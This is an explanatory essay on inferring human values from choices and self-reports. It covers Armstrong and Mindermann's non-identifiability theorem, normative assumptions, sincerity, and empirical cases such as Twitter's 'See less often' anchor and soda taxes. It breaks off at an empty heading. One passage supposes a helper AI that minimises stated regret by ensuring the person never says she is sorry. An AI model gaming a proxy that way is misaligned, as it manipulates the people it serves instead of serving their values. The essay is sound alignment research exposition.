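# Can what people say about their values settle what their choices leave open?

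## Why choices alone do not show what a person values

Preference inference means working out what a person values from evidence, usually from what the person does. Economists have long done this under the name "revealed preference". They assume that buyers choose rationally and infer their preferences from their purchases. Computer scientists do it through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and estimates the goals behind them, often so that a machine can pursue the same goals. Both methods need an assumption about how well people choose. People procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, and they do so in regular patterns rather than at random, so any given choice may reflect a value or a mistake. What people say they want might help settle what their choices leave open, but it would have to settle a great deal, because choices alone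 leave nearly everything open.

A woman eats a slice of cake every evening. It may be a small pleasure that she is right to allow herself, or she may prefer not to eat it but fail to resist when there is cake in the kitchen. Counting the slices cannot show which is true. A friend who wants to help her needs to know, because the friend should bring cake in the first case and take it away in the second.

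### Policies, planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalizes this difficulty. A person's policy, π, specifies what they do in every situation, including situations that never come up. A reward function, R, describes what the person values by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner, p, is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the person turns values into actions, including all of their good sense, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy when p(R) = π, and each compatible pair is one candidate explanation of the person's behavior.

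Two different pairs of R and p can lead to the woman eating the cake. If she eats it because she enjoys it, R gives a high score to eating it and p selects the action with the highest score. If she eats it because she fails to resist, R gives a higher score to leaving it alone, but p selects eating whenever something sweet is within reach.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the woman's policy π completely, including what she would do on a diet or after a doctor's warning, so further watching would add nothing. Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the function that returns π for every reward function. The converse half of the theorem holds by definition, since a planner that can produce π must do so from some reward function. Her behaviour therefore rules out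 no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce it from any reward function. Many planner-reward pairs produce exactly the same policy, so observation cannot determine which pair is hers. This is called behavioural non-identifiability.

Observing more of the woman's choices would not settle what she values. Suppose she walks home the long way round to avoid the bakery. This looks like the act of someone who wants to stop eating cake. But her planner might also include misplaced guilt about sweet things, in which case she loves cake and the detour is the mistake. Each new observation adds to the policy that has to be explained, and either explanation can be extended to cover it.

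Armstrong makes the same point with the example of a simple machine, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research). The machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the next flip, and so on. One reading is that the machine's goal is to press the first button and the switch overrides that goal, as coercive brain surgery would override a person's. Another is that its goal is to press the second button and the switch frees it from a constraint, much as a person might escape a tiresome social obligation. A third is that the switch changes which button is rewarding. Even an observer who knows the machine's complete algorithm has no grounds for preferring one of these readings.

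A helper that guesses a person's values wrongly can serve that person badly. Its regret is the difference between the value that the best possible policy would achieve and the value that its own policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had proved about corrupted reward signals. The theorem is that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The helper cannot rule out that reward function from the person's behaviour alone.

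Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, encountered this problem in practice. In an interview with Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he described experiments in which he and his colleagues trained a neural network to learn a simulated person's planner and reward function together, with the sole objective of matching the person's behaviour. The learned planner and reward function together produced the right behaviour, but when the researchers optimised the learned reward function, they obtained about zero true reward on average, the same as a random reward function would have earned in those tasks. To do better, they had to add something that the behaviour did not contain. In one version, they supplied the true reward functions for some of the tasks so that the network could learn the biases there and apply them elsewhere. In another, they first trained the planner to choose optimally and then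 let it adjust from there to fit the simulated person, which Shah said worked reasonably well.

### Three degenerate explanations

The all-purpose planner in the proof looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether Occam's razor would rule out the absurd pairs. They built three such pairs, which they call degenerate, directly from the policy.

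The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward function, and its partner is a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the woman wants nothing, and eats cake because that is what she does. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate score. Its partner is a reward function, R_π, that gives 1 to whatever π prescribes in each situation and 0 to every other action, so she always takes the action with the highest score. On this account she values doing exactly what she does at each moment and never makes a mistake. The last pair reverses both signs of the greedy pair. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest score, and −R_π gives the lowest score to whatever she does. On this account she detests everything she does, including eating cake, and makes the worst available choice each time.

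These accounts differ about as much as accounts of a person can, yet all three reproduce her behaviour perfectly, in every situation.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy π, because a program that outputs the pair needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function and get π. Each degenerate pair can also be built from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "return π whatever the input" or "score 1 for what π does and 0 otherwise". The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

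The same reasoning applies to a sensible pair and its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so both pairs produce the same choices. If (p, R) describes a woman who likes cake and mostly acts on her tastes, then (−p, −R) describes a woman with exactly the opposite tastes who mostly acts against them. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so the two explanations are about equally complex, but a helper who trusted the wrong one would work against everything she cares about.

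Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which flipping a sign or picking a maximum takes little code. The condition matters because someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and everything else takes pages. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent pair is still simple, and so are the other two, provided that the planner can read the program that computes the reward function. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not rule out the indifferent pair, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy ones. Shah, in an introductory note to Armstrong's post, was more cautious about machine learning. Because the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, he took it as suggestive, not conclusive,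 about the techniques that engineers use to keep their models simple.

The proofs show that degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be, but they do not show that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgement about what the woman wants and where she makes mistakes, is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In the anchoring effect, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number shift what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of rationality vary, so choosing one set takes extra information, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

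These considerations show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too, and the conjecture is about the difference between them. Human behaviour comes from minds that have something like wants and weaknesses, so the shortest program for the woman's policy might represent a taste for cake and a limited power to resist it. The degenerate pairs, which have to contain the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. One reply is that a reasonable pair also specifies which actions are errors, and that this is additional information unless some short procedure can extract it from the policy. No one has found such a procedure, which is some evidence, but far from proof, that none exists. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about double negation stands. Simplicity would then favour the sensible reading over its opposite by only the length of a couple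 of minus signs, which is very little basis for a judgement about someone's life.

### Ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder problem that is easy to confuse with this one. Even if the observer knows the planner, several reward functions may fit the available data. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of this ambiguity. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, does not change the agent's preferences. The second is that the observer has seen the agent in too few situations. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y along the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when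 x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, then y has value of its own, and the experimenter has learned something about how much. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could recover the reward function to any desired precision, except for the added constant and the multiplier, unless the agent values everything equally. The number of experiments needed would be small, growing with the logarithm of the number of states.

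Related results hold for agents that are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially in the option's value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that such an agent's behaviour in a single environment does not determine its reward function. An observer can pick any number for how good it is to be in each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour. If the observer sees the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or discounting the future at two different rates, the reward function is fixed up to a constant.

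*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that in environments with exogenous variables, no number of observed experts is enough to determine the reward function. But according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the remaining ambiguity is often harmless, because all plausible reward functions may lead to the same outcome in a given application.

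These results all hold the planner fixed. Amin and Singh's agent is optimal by assumption, and the agent that Cao and colleagues study errs only in one known way. Suppose the cake is on a high shelf and the woman fetches a ladder. An observer who knows that she chooses well learns that she values cake more than she minds the climb, which narrows the range of reward functions she could have. An observer who does not know how she chooses learns that she has either a strong taste or a strong compulsion, which does not narrow that range.

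### Normative assumptions

Choosing between the pairs requires an assumption that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, which Armstrong's post *normative assumptions regret* defines as one that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. An observer can make the assumption at the start, by treating some pairs as more likely than others, or later, by making an extra adjustment whenever a certain kind of evidence appears. Either way, no data could confirm or refute it, because the pairs it distinguishes make identical predictions. Armstrong concludes that such assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not merely a means of discovering it. He and Mindermann compare this to Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

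Many familiar methods contain an unstated normative assumption. Someone who models people as noisily rational assumes that errors are random, and so must interpret any error a person makes regularly as something the person wants. They would conclude that the woman who eats cake every night wants to eat it, without considering that she may be failing to resist it.

Yet people make these judgements about one another all the time, apparently without much trouble. Almost everyone who hears about anchoring regards it as a bias, rather than as evidence that people value paying more after seeing a high number. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people had only observation to go on, we would expect them to agree far less than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour.

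It is much less clear what those assumptions are. Shah, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, finds it perplexing that people so easily tell rational from anti-rational behaviour. He suggests that they have built-in expectations about how behaviour relates to preference, perhaps that others are fairly good at getting what they want. One reader of his essay proposed that people understand others by roughly simulating them with their own, similar brains, which would explain why they have more trouble with people whose minds work very differently from theirs. Either idea would explain the agreement, but neither shows that the shared assumptions are right.

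Speech is an obvious place to look for better ones, although talking is also behaviour and so part of the policy. The woman might give a self-report, such as "I love cake," or a verbal correction to a friend who has brought dessert, such as "Not that one, something without sugar." She might explain a mistake by saying "I only ate it because I was tired," or state a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, such as "I wish I didn't want it." Most listeners would take each remark to favour some explanations of her evenings over others, but only because they already assume something about when people speak truthfully about themselves.

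## What a statement adds when speaking is itself an action

Shah notes in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that speech is behaviour too. When the woman with the cake says "I love cake," this adds one fact to her policy, that she says those words in this situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem still applies, so every reward function has some planner that maps it to a policy of eating the cake and saying that sentence. The degenerate pairs fit her words as well as her eating. On the indifferent account, she says the sentence but wants nothing. On the greedy account, she values saying it at that moment, and on the anti-greedy account, she detests saying it but does so anyway.

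Her words alone therefore exclude no reward function. A listener who concludes that she likes cake is also assuming that statements of this kind tend to report the speaker's values truly. This sincerity assumption is a normative assumption, and all of the exclusion comes from it.

### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong works through a small case in the first of two posts called *Normative assumptions*, which takes regret as its example. Someone has a 50% chance of receiving a sword and a 50% chance of receiving an iPhone. They then say either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift." Armstrong treats the two sentences as bare acts that mean nothing in themselves, and describes what the person values with four numbers, any of which may be negative:

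- α is how much more the sword is worth to them than the iPhone.
- β is the extra reward they get from saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whichever gift arrived.
- γ is a further reward for saying "happy" that applies only after the sword.
- δ is a further reward for saying "happy" that applies only after the iPhone.

He allows two planners. The rational planner, p, always picks the action with the higher reward, and the anti-rational planner, −p, always picks the one with the lower reward.

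Suppose the person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. After the sword, saying "happy" brings β + γ more than saying "unhappy". A rational person says "happy" only if this difference is at least zero, so γ ≥ −β. After the iPhone, the difference is β + δ. A rational person says "unhappy" only if this difference is at most zero, so −β ≥ δ. Together these give γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. For an anti-rational person, both inequalities are reversed, so γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

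Neither line contains α. The gift arrived by chance, so nothing the person did shows which gift they wanted. Two possible planners and two possible signs of α leave four kinds of person, all of whom behave identically.

If we also assume that stated regret is accurate, then the person was happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone, so α ≥ 0. This leaves two kinds of person. One is rational, wants the sword and likes to say so (for instance, β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1). The other is anti-rational and also wants the sword, but has β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1, and so would get more reward from lying that they were unhappy with the sword and happy with the iPhone. They tell the truth because they always choose the statement that gives them less reward.

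The assumption settles α, which is what a friend choosing a present needs to know, but leaves the planner open. It also rules out the exact double negative of the honest sword-lover, which simplicity could not do. This double negative is an anti-rational person who wants the iPhone, wants to say so honestly and fails, and the assumption excludes them because their α is negative.

### When speech and choice go wrong together

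Real statements are only fairly reliable, whereas Armstrong's assumption is all or nothing. A numerical example shows what "reliable" has to mean here. Suppose the woman either wants cake or wants to avoid it, and her planner either carries out her wishes or inverts them. An observer who thinks all four combinations are equally likely sees her eat a slice. Two combinations remain possible, each with a probability of 50%: she wants cake and acts on it, or she wants to avoid cake and does the opposite.

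Then she says "I love cake." Suppose first that such statements are right 90% of the time, whatever her planner does to her choices. She would have a 90% chance of saying this if she wants cake and a 10% chance if she wants to avoid it, so the even odds become nine to one in favor of her wanting cake. Suppose instead that the planner that inverts her choices also inverts her speech. If she wants to avoid cake, she would now say "I love cake" 90% of the time, because the planner reverses what she would otherwise have said. The statement is then equally likely under both remaining explanations, so the odds stay even.

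| What she wants | What her planner does | At the start | After she eats | After she speaks, if only choices are inverted | After she speaks, if speech is inverted too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Carries out her wishes | 25% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| To avoid cake | Carries out her wishes | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cake | Inverts them | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| To avoid cake | Inverts them | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

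A statement is evidence about values only to the extent that errors in speech can be separated from errors in choice. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a woman who inverts her choices also inverts her speech. Hearing her say she wants cake then raises the probability that she does from 50% to about 64%. However often she repeats it, the probability never passes two thirds, because a woman who inverts both her choices and her speech would repeat it just as often as a sincere one.

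Nobody inverts every wish, but milder versions are familiar. A craving that makes someone eat may also make them insist, while it lasts, that they want to eat. A listener who treats what they say as independent evidence of what they want counts the craving twice.

The observer can add the sincerity assumption to this calculation in two ways, which Armstrong regards as equivalent. The first is to make an extra update after hearing the statement. Ordinary reasoning leaves the sincere woman and her double negative at even odds, and the observer then multiplies the odds by nine in favour of sincerity. The second is to choose a prior that makes the sincere explanation nine times as likely as its double negative for every policy in which she talks this way. Both methods give the sincere explanation 90% and its double negative 10%. The choice between them depends on which is easier to compute, since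 either one can be tractable when the other is not.

Some prior over planners is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy given a reward function as P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p)P(p), summed over all planners, and point out that it is undefined without P(p). The "equally likely" in the example was already a choice of prior. A reader of Armstrong's *reward learning summary* proposed a less arbitrary one, which scores each planner by its average reward over randomly chosen reward functions and treats high scorers as more likely to exist. A planner that inverts both choices and speech would score terribly, so this prior would nearly eliminate it. The prior would lower the probability of the craving much less, because the craving leaves a person competent at almost everything else.

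### From a known reward to an unknown planner

As the summary describes, observers of choices can't learn anything about a person's reward function without assumptions about her planner, or vice versa. If a trusted statement establishes what she wants, her choices show how well she gets it. What observers learn about her planner this way can help them interpret her choices in matters she has never discussed.

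Armstrong extends the gift example by letting the person do things that make the sword more or less likely. If they try to get it and later say they are happy with it, they look rational. If they try to avoid it and then say they wanted it, they look anti-rational. With two decisions, the observer also has to consider mixed planners that are rational about getting things and anti-rational about speaking, or the reverse. These take longer to describe because the description has to state where the planner changes sign. A preference for simpler descriptions could not choose between a pair and its double negative, but it can count against mixed planners. For example, if someone goes after the sword and says they are glad to have it, describing them as honest and rational takes one rule for both decisions, while describing them as a failed liar takes two.

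Armstrong expects repeated variants of the experiment to strengthen this conclusion. They do so against any explanation that needs a new exception for each trial. But the explanation that the person botches every lie needs only one exception, however many trials there are, so its complexity never counts heavily against it. The trials also don't rule out the indifferent planner, a person who wants the sword, as they say, but whose actions have nothing to do with their wants. Neither possibility matters much to a friend choosing between a sword and an iPhone, since the person wants the sword in both cases. The indifferent planner matters a great deal for any gift the person has never mentioned, because if that explanation were true, their choices would be no guide at all.

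Inferring an unknown planner from known rewards works in simulation. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) report the experiments that Shah later described in his interview with Filan. They simulated twelve agents moving around small grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations, and some were too confident or too cautious about slipping off course. Each kind also had a noisy version. In one version of the experiment, the network received 7,000 examples of an agent's behaviour with the true rewards attached, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 further grids from behaviour alone. Acting on the inferred rewards would have earned 89.5% of the maximum, averaged across the agents, compared with 79.7% when assuming that every agent was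 noisily rational and 67.0% when assuming that every agent was optimal.

The figure was 2.6% for the network that had not seen true rewards, yet this network predicted behaviour better. After the walls were rearranged, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 62.0% for the network that had seen true rewards.

What people say would have to replace the known rewards, and it would be a weaker substitute. The network received the true rewards in seven eighths of the cases, whereas people comment on few of their choices and are sometimes wrong. The method also assumes that an agent plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar situations, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases for different tasks. Learning the planner from data made the method more flexible but less effective. The researchers recovered 86.9% of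 the maximum reward with the learned planner, compared with 98.1% with an exact model of the optimal agent's planning.

Economists use the same step when they are confident about the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats behaviour as the product of a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future. When the rules of a game set the reward, as for a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, researchers can go on to estimate the server's beliefs. Most of what people value has no such rules, so researchers have to rely on what people say they value.

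### Politeness, habit and other complications

The short rule "stated regret is accurate" often fails in ordinary life. Armstrong asks whether the person is speaking privately, to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present, or about a different gift altogether. In his model, politeness is a large positive β. If β = 5, γ = 1 and δ = −1, the person says "happy" after either gift, because 5 + 1 and 5 − 1 are both positive. A reader of the post imagined the reverse, a "hyperregret disorder" in which someone regrets every choice they make, which amounts to a large negative β. Each of these people would say the same thing whichever gift they preferred, so in the cake calculation their statements would leave the odds at 50/50.

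An observer can repair the rule by adding conditions, such as believing regret that people express in private, discounting what they say in front of the giver, and ignoring people who regret everything. But each condition lengthens the assumption, and Armstrong concedes that this removes the benefit of simplicity. Simplicity helped because one short rule fixed the reward. If the rule needs a long description of when it applies, the observer again has to separate complicated biases from actual values, this time in speech. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A complete list of the conditions under which people describe themselves accurately would be a large part of that account.

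Armstrong still thinks the rule "stated regret is often correct" is somewhat useful, and that a better understanding of regret, perhaps from asking people whether theirs was genuine, would make it more useful. He also warns against relying on it alone, because a helper that aimed only to minimize stated regret could succeed by making sure the woman never said she was sorry, whatever she had eaten.

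His second post called *Normative assumptions*, on answers, emotions and narratives, asks why anyone should use only regret and not everything people say about their values. One obstacle is that people lie. Engineers might train a system on statements that people have labelled as lies or truths, but those labels are also statements by people. If one group speaks and another labels, the second group's biases determine what counts as a bias in the first.

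Armstrong offers a way round this in *Using lying to detect human values*. People who claim values that they plainly do not hold often grimace and hesitate, as they do when they lie about facts. He suggests that people have a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts to them, so lying about either triggers the same responses. A machine could learn to detect lies about checkable facts and then apply what it learned to statements about values. This replaces the sincerity assumption with a narrower one that researchers can partly test, that lying about values resembles lying about facts. The method would not catch sincere error. As a reader of the post objected, people who call themselves kind or fond of animals while behaving otherwise mostly believe what they say, so they show no sign of lying.

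Deciding which circumstances make a statement unreliable also partly means deciding what matters to people. Armstrong imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers offer more after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more after the seller compliments them than after the seller insults them. The third is the same as the second, but the whole exchange is broadcast to the world. He would call the first shift in price a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between, although the behaviour is the same each time. Similarly, when a person thanks a formal relative, their wish not to hurt the relative distorts what they say about the gift, but that wish may also be one of the things they value most.

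### Defining values or discovering them

Armstrong claims that normative assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function. This is a problem for the cake example, which treated the woman's statement as "90% reliable". Reliability is normally a rate of agreement with the truth, but on Armstrong's view there is no truth about what she values until someone adopts such an assumption. The 90% would then be the weight someone has decided to give her words, and no evidence could show that it should have been 70%. The remaining question is whether the assumption yields a definition of her values that people would accept on reflection. Armstrong is lukewarm about the regret assumption, and no more enthusiastic about a broader procedure that would collect many statements about values, along with people's comments on those statements, and fit a model to them all. He expects that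 procedure to be useful in ordinary cases and to fail hideously in some unusual ones.

Armstrong's best evidence that people's values are not fully defined comes from opinion surveys. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. When this question came first, 36% agreed, but 73% agreed when it followed a question about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Support for the American journalists also depended on the order, at 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. Armstrong suggests that many respondents mildly supported both nationalism and press freedom, and that the first question made one of them more prominent. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected their real values.

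Anyone who settles such a conflict must make a choice that isn't neutral. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* gives the example of whether people reveal their true values when drunk. Armstrong responds by asking whether the person wants that to be true, and adds that they will probably decide while sober.

A realist holds that there is a fact about what the woman values and that the sincerity assumption is true or false of her. A reader of *Normative assumptions* complained that Armstrong had assumed the opposite view without arguing for it. The realist can accept the theorem, because it concerns what an observer can infer from a policy, and two people with the same policy may differ internally. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) adopts functionalism, the view that a system's inputs, internal processing and outputs together determine its mental states. If functionalism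 is right, the facts that the policy leaves open may lie in the processing. Sincerity would then be a claim about mechanism, roughly that the state that moves the woman towards the cake also shapes what she says about it, and researchers could in principle find it false.

An example in an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann helps the realist's case. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that pair. Her call fits both explanations. But if someone could read her algorithm and found that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, it would be clear that she wants the money.

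The two authors attach the condition that the variables in her algorithm must mean what their names suggest. A brain's parts have no names written on them, so someone has to say which of its states are estimates and which are wants. Complete knowledge of the algorithm in Armstrong's button-pressing machine still supported three readings. Petersen counts this as an unsolved problem and accepts that looking at a machine's internal state is not usually enough to establish what it values.

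The survey and the poker game suggest that each side is right about different cases. The Americans of 1950 may have had no settled view about communist journalists before someone asked them, and a procedure that assigns them one is closer to deciding their view than to measuring it. If a woman has eaten cake every evening for years and has thought about it, there is more likely to be a fact about what she values, which her words could report well or badly. The two views differ in practice on what could show that the sincerity assumption was mistaken. On the realist view, evidence about the processes that produce her words and choices could show this. On Armstrong's view, the assumption would be mistaken if people, including the woman herself, saw what it implied about her and refused to accept it.

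## Measuring preferences with self-reports and choices together

If there is a fact about what the woman with the cake values, her choices and her statements are both imperfect measures of it. An observer can check these measures against each other, but not against the value itself. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades, and their results show how much we can learn from agreement among sources.

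### Three sources and their mirror image

In a hypothetical large group, each person either wants cake in the house or would rather not have it there. An observer knows whether each person buys cake, whether they tell a friend they want it, and whether they write in a diary that they want it. Purchases are right about what the person wants 70% of the time, remarks to friends 80%, and diaries 90%. These rates are the same for people who want cake in the house and people who would rather not have it there. The errors are independent, so a misleading purchase makes a misleading diary entry no more likely. The observer does not know the three accuracy rates.

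Two readings agree when both are right or both are wrong. Purchases and remarks therefore agree in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases. Purchases and diaries agree in 66%, and remarks and diaries in 74%. The observer can count these agreements without knowing what anyone wants.

The accuracies can be calculated from the counts. A source's edge over guessing is twice its accuracy minus one, which is 0.4 for purchases, 0.6 for remarks and 0.8 for diaries. Twice the agreement rate between two sources, minus one, equals the product of their edges. This product is 0.24 for purchases and remarks, 0.32 for purchases and diaries, and 0.48 for remarks and diaries. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.16, the square of the edge for purchases. That edge is therefore 0.4, which means an accuracy of 70%, and the other two accuracies can be found the same way.

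However, 0.16 is also the square of −0.4. With that root, purchases are right 30% of the time, remarks 20% and diaries 10%. This solution fits every pattern of readings as well as the first if we also swap the shares of people who want and don't want cake. Suppose the two groups are equally large and all three readings for someone are "yes". The first solution gives odds of 84 to 1 that this person wants cake, and the second gives the same odds that they don't. This is a statistical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's double negative, and collecting more cases does not remove it.

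Assuming that people are right more often than not removes this ambiguity. The observer needs to assume this about only one source, because fixing the sign of one edge fixes the other two. This is a much weaker assumption than the 90% in the earlier cake example, which the observer had to supply. Here the observer can work out the figures from the agreement rates, which also show how to weigh sources that conflict. For example, if someone buys cake but tells a friend and writes in a diary that they don't want it, the probability that they want it is about 6%.

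Two sources would not be enough to determine how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 62% fits accuracies of 70% and 80%, or one perfect source and one that is right 62% of the time. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) builds on a theorem by J. Kruskal about three-way tables to give general results for latent class models, which sort cases into unobserved groups by their observed answers. For two groups, three yes-or-no sources almost always determine the size of each group and every source's error rates, even if a source errs more often in one group than in the other. The exceptions include cases where a source's answers are unrelated to the groups. For three or four groups, five such sources are enough.

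The theorem requires the number of groups to be known and the sources to be independent within each group. Even then, it determines the groups only up to "label swapping", meaning that exchanging their names changes nothing in the data. Allman and colleagues regard this as unimportant for most practical purposes, and it is unimportant for a biologist sorting bacteria into types. But someone deciding whether to bring cake needs to know which of the two groups is which.

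### Naming the groups with an anchor

One way to fix the names is to choose a single behaviour and decide in advance what it means. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this at Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. Recommendation systems usually predict whether a user will engage with an item, such as by clicking or replying. But people also reply because they are angry and watch videos because they can't resist them. The researchers wanted to estimate the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it.

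Let V be 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if the user gives a certain kind of explicit feedback, which the researchers call the anchor. The designer has to specify P(V=1|A=1), the probability that a user who gives this feedback values the item. The anchor must also meet three conditions:

- Whatever else the user has done, the chance of giving the feedback differs between items they value and items they don't.
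- No other behaviour in the model depends on the feedback, which usually comes last.
- Once the user has given the feedback, the earlier actions that made it more likely say nothing further about whether they value the item.

Milli and colleagues prove that under these conditions four quantities determine the probability that an item is valued, given all behaviour. They are the designer's figure for the anchor, the overall share of valued items, the observed frequencies of all the behaviours, and how often the actions leading up to the feedback occur with valued and with unvalued items.

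A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Suppose users never give negative feedback on an item they value, and half of all items are valued. Users open 20% of all items, but only 10% of those that receive negative feedback. If opening and feedback are unrelated among unvalued items, users open 10% of all unvalued items. Items that are opened but not valued then make up 0.5 × 10% = 5% of all items, a quarter of the 20% that users open. An opened item therefore has a 75% chance of being valued.

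On Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button, and the researchers assumed that users who clicked it did not value the notification, so they set P(V=1|A=1) to zero. They fitted the model to three days of data on how millions of users interacted with notifications that an algorithm had selected, and set the overall share of valued notifications to one half. To estimate how people behave towards valued and unvalued items, they compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by the algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They describe this step as a heuristic that needs care, since an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more clicks without providing more value.

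The simplest version of the model, which treated all behaviours as independent once value is fixed, failed badly, with most of its estimated probabilities negative. In the simplified case, this can happen if users often open an item to find out whether they dislike it. Perhaps 60% of the items that receive negative feedback will then have been opened. The estimate for opened but unvalued items would be 30% of all items, which is more than the 20% that users open in total.

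A second version included only the dependencies that the software enforced, such as having to open a notification before replying to its tweet. The starting probability that a user valued a notification was 50%, and this version estimated it at 32% after a click and 57% after a reply. The researchers then noticed that people tended to click or open a notification before pressing "See less often", although they didn't have to. With this dependency added, the estimates rose to 65% after a click, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply.

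The normative assumption is that nobody ever presses "See less often" on a notification they value. This is plausible, but it would be wrong about someone who enjoys an account's posts and presses the button to break the habit of reading them. Milli and colleagues rejected the "Favorite" button as a positive anchor for a similar reason, since people use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. Their test of the model relies on a second judgement, about which actions show that people value something. They expected every behaviour except opting out of notifications to raise the probability of value, and preferred the version that met this expectation, though the added dependency also has independent support in what users did. They consider validation unfinished and suggest comparing the estimates with surveys in which users say what they value.

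### Soft drinks

Economists have combined self-reports with choices to estimate how much of what people buy is a mistake. In *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky combined Nielsen Homescan records of household purchases with their own survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control. The survey answers allowed them to separate a taste for soft drinks from misjudged health effects and weak self-control. If two households like soft drinks equally, but the one with more knowledge and self-control buys six litres a month while the other buys ten, the extra four litres count as bias.

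The normative assumption is that what a person would buy if they understood nutrition and had full self-control shows their values. Without it, the same four litres could be a pleasure that well-informed, disciplined people deny themselves. The comparison also needs the factual assumption that the households don't differ in some unmeasured taste. That assumption could easily be false, because people who don't care for soft drinks never have to resist them and may therefore rate their own self-control as good. The analysis would then count part of a difference in taste as a difference in bias.

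Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimate that the best federal tax on sugary drinks would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, or roughly 12 to 25 cents on a twelve-ounce can. The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60% lower, because residents can shop outside it. These figures depend on buyers' bias, but also on how strongly buyers respond to prices and how much weight the government gives to poorer households. The normative assumption still affects the recommended tax, because an economist who took every purchase as an expression of the buyer's values would have no bias to correct and would have to justify the tax on other grounds.

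### Time on the phone

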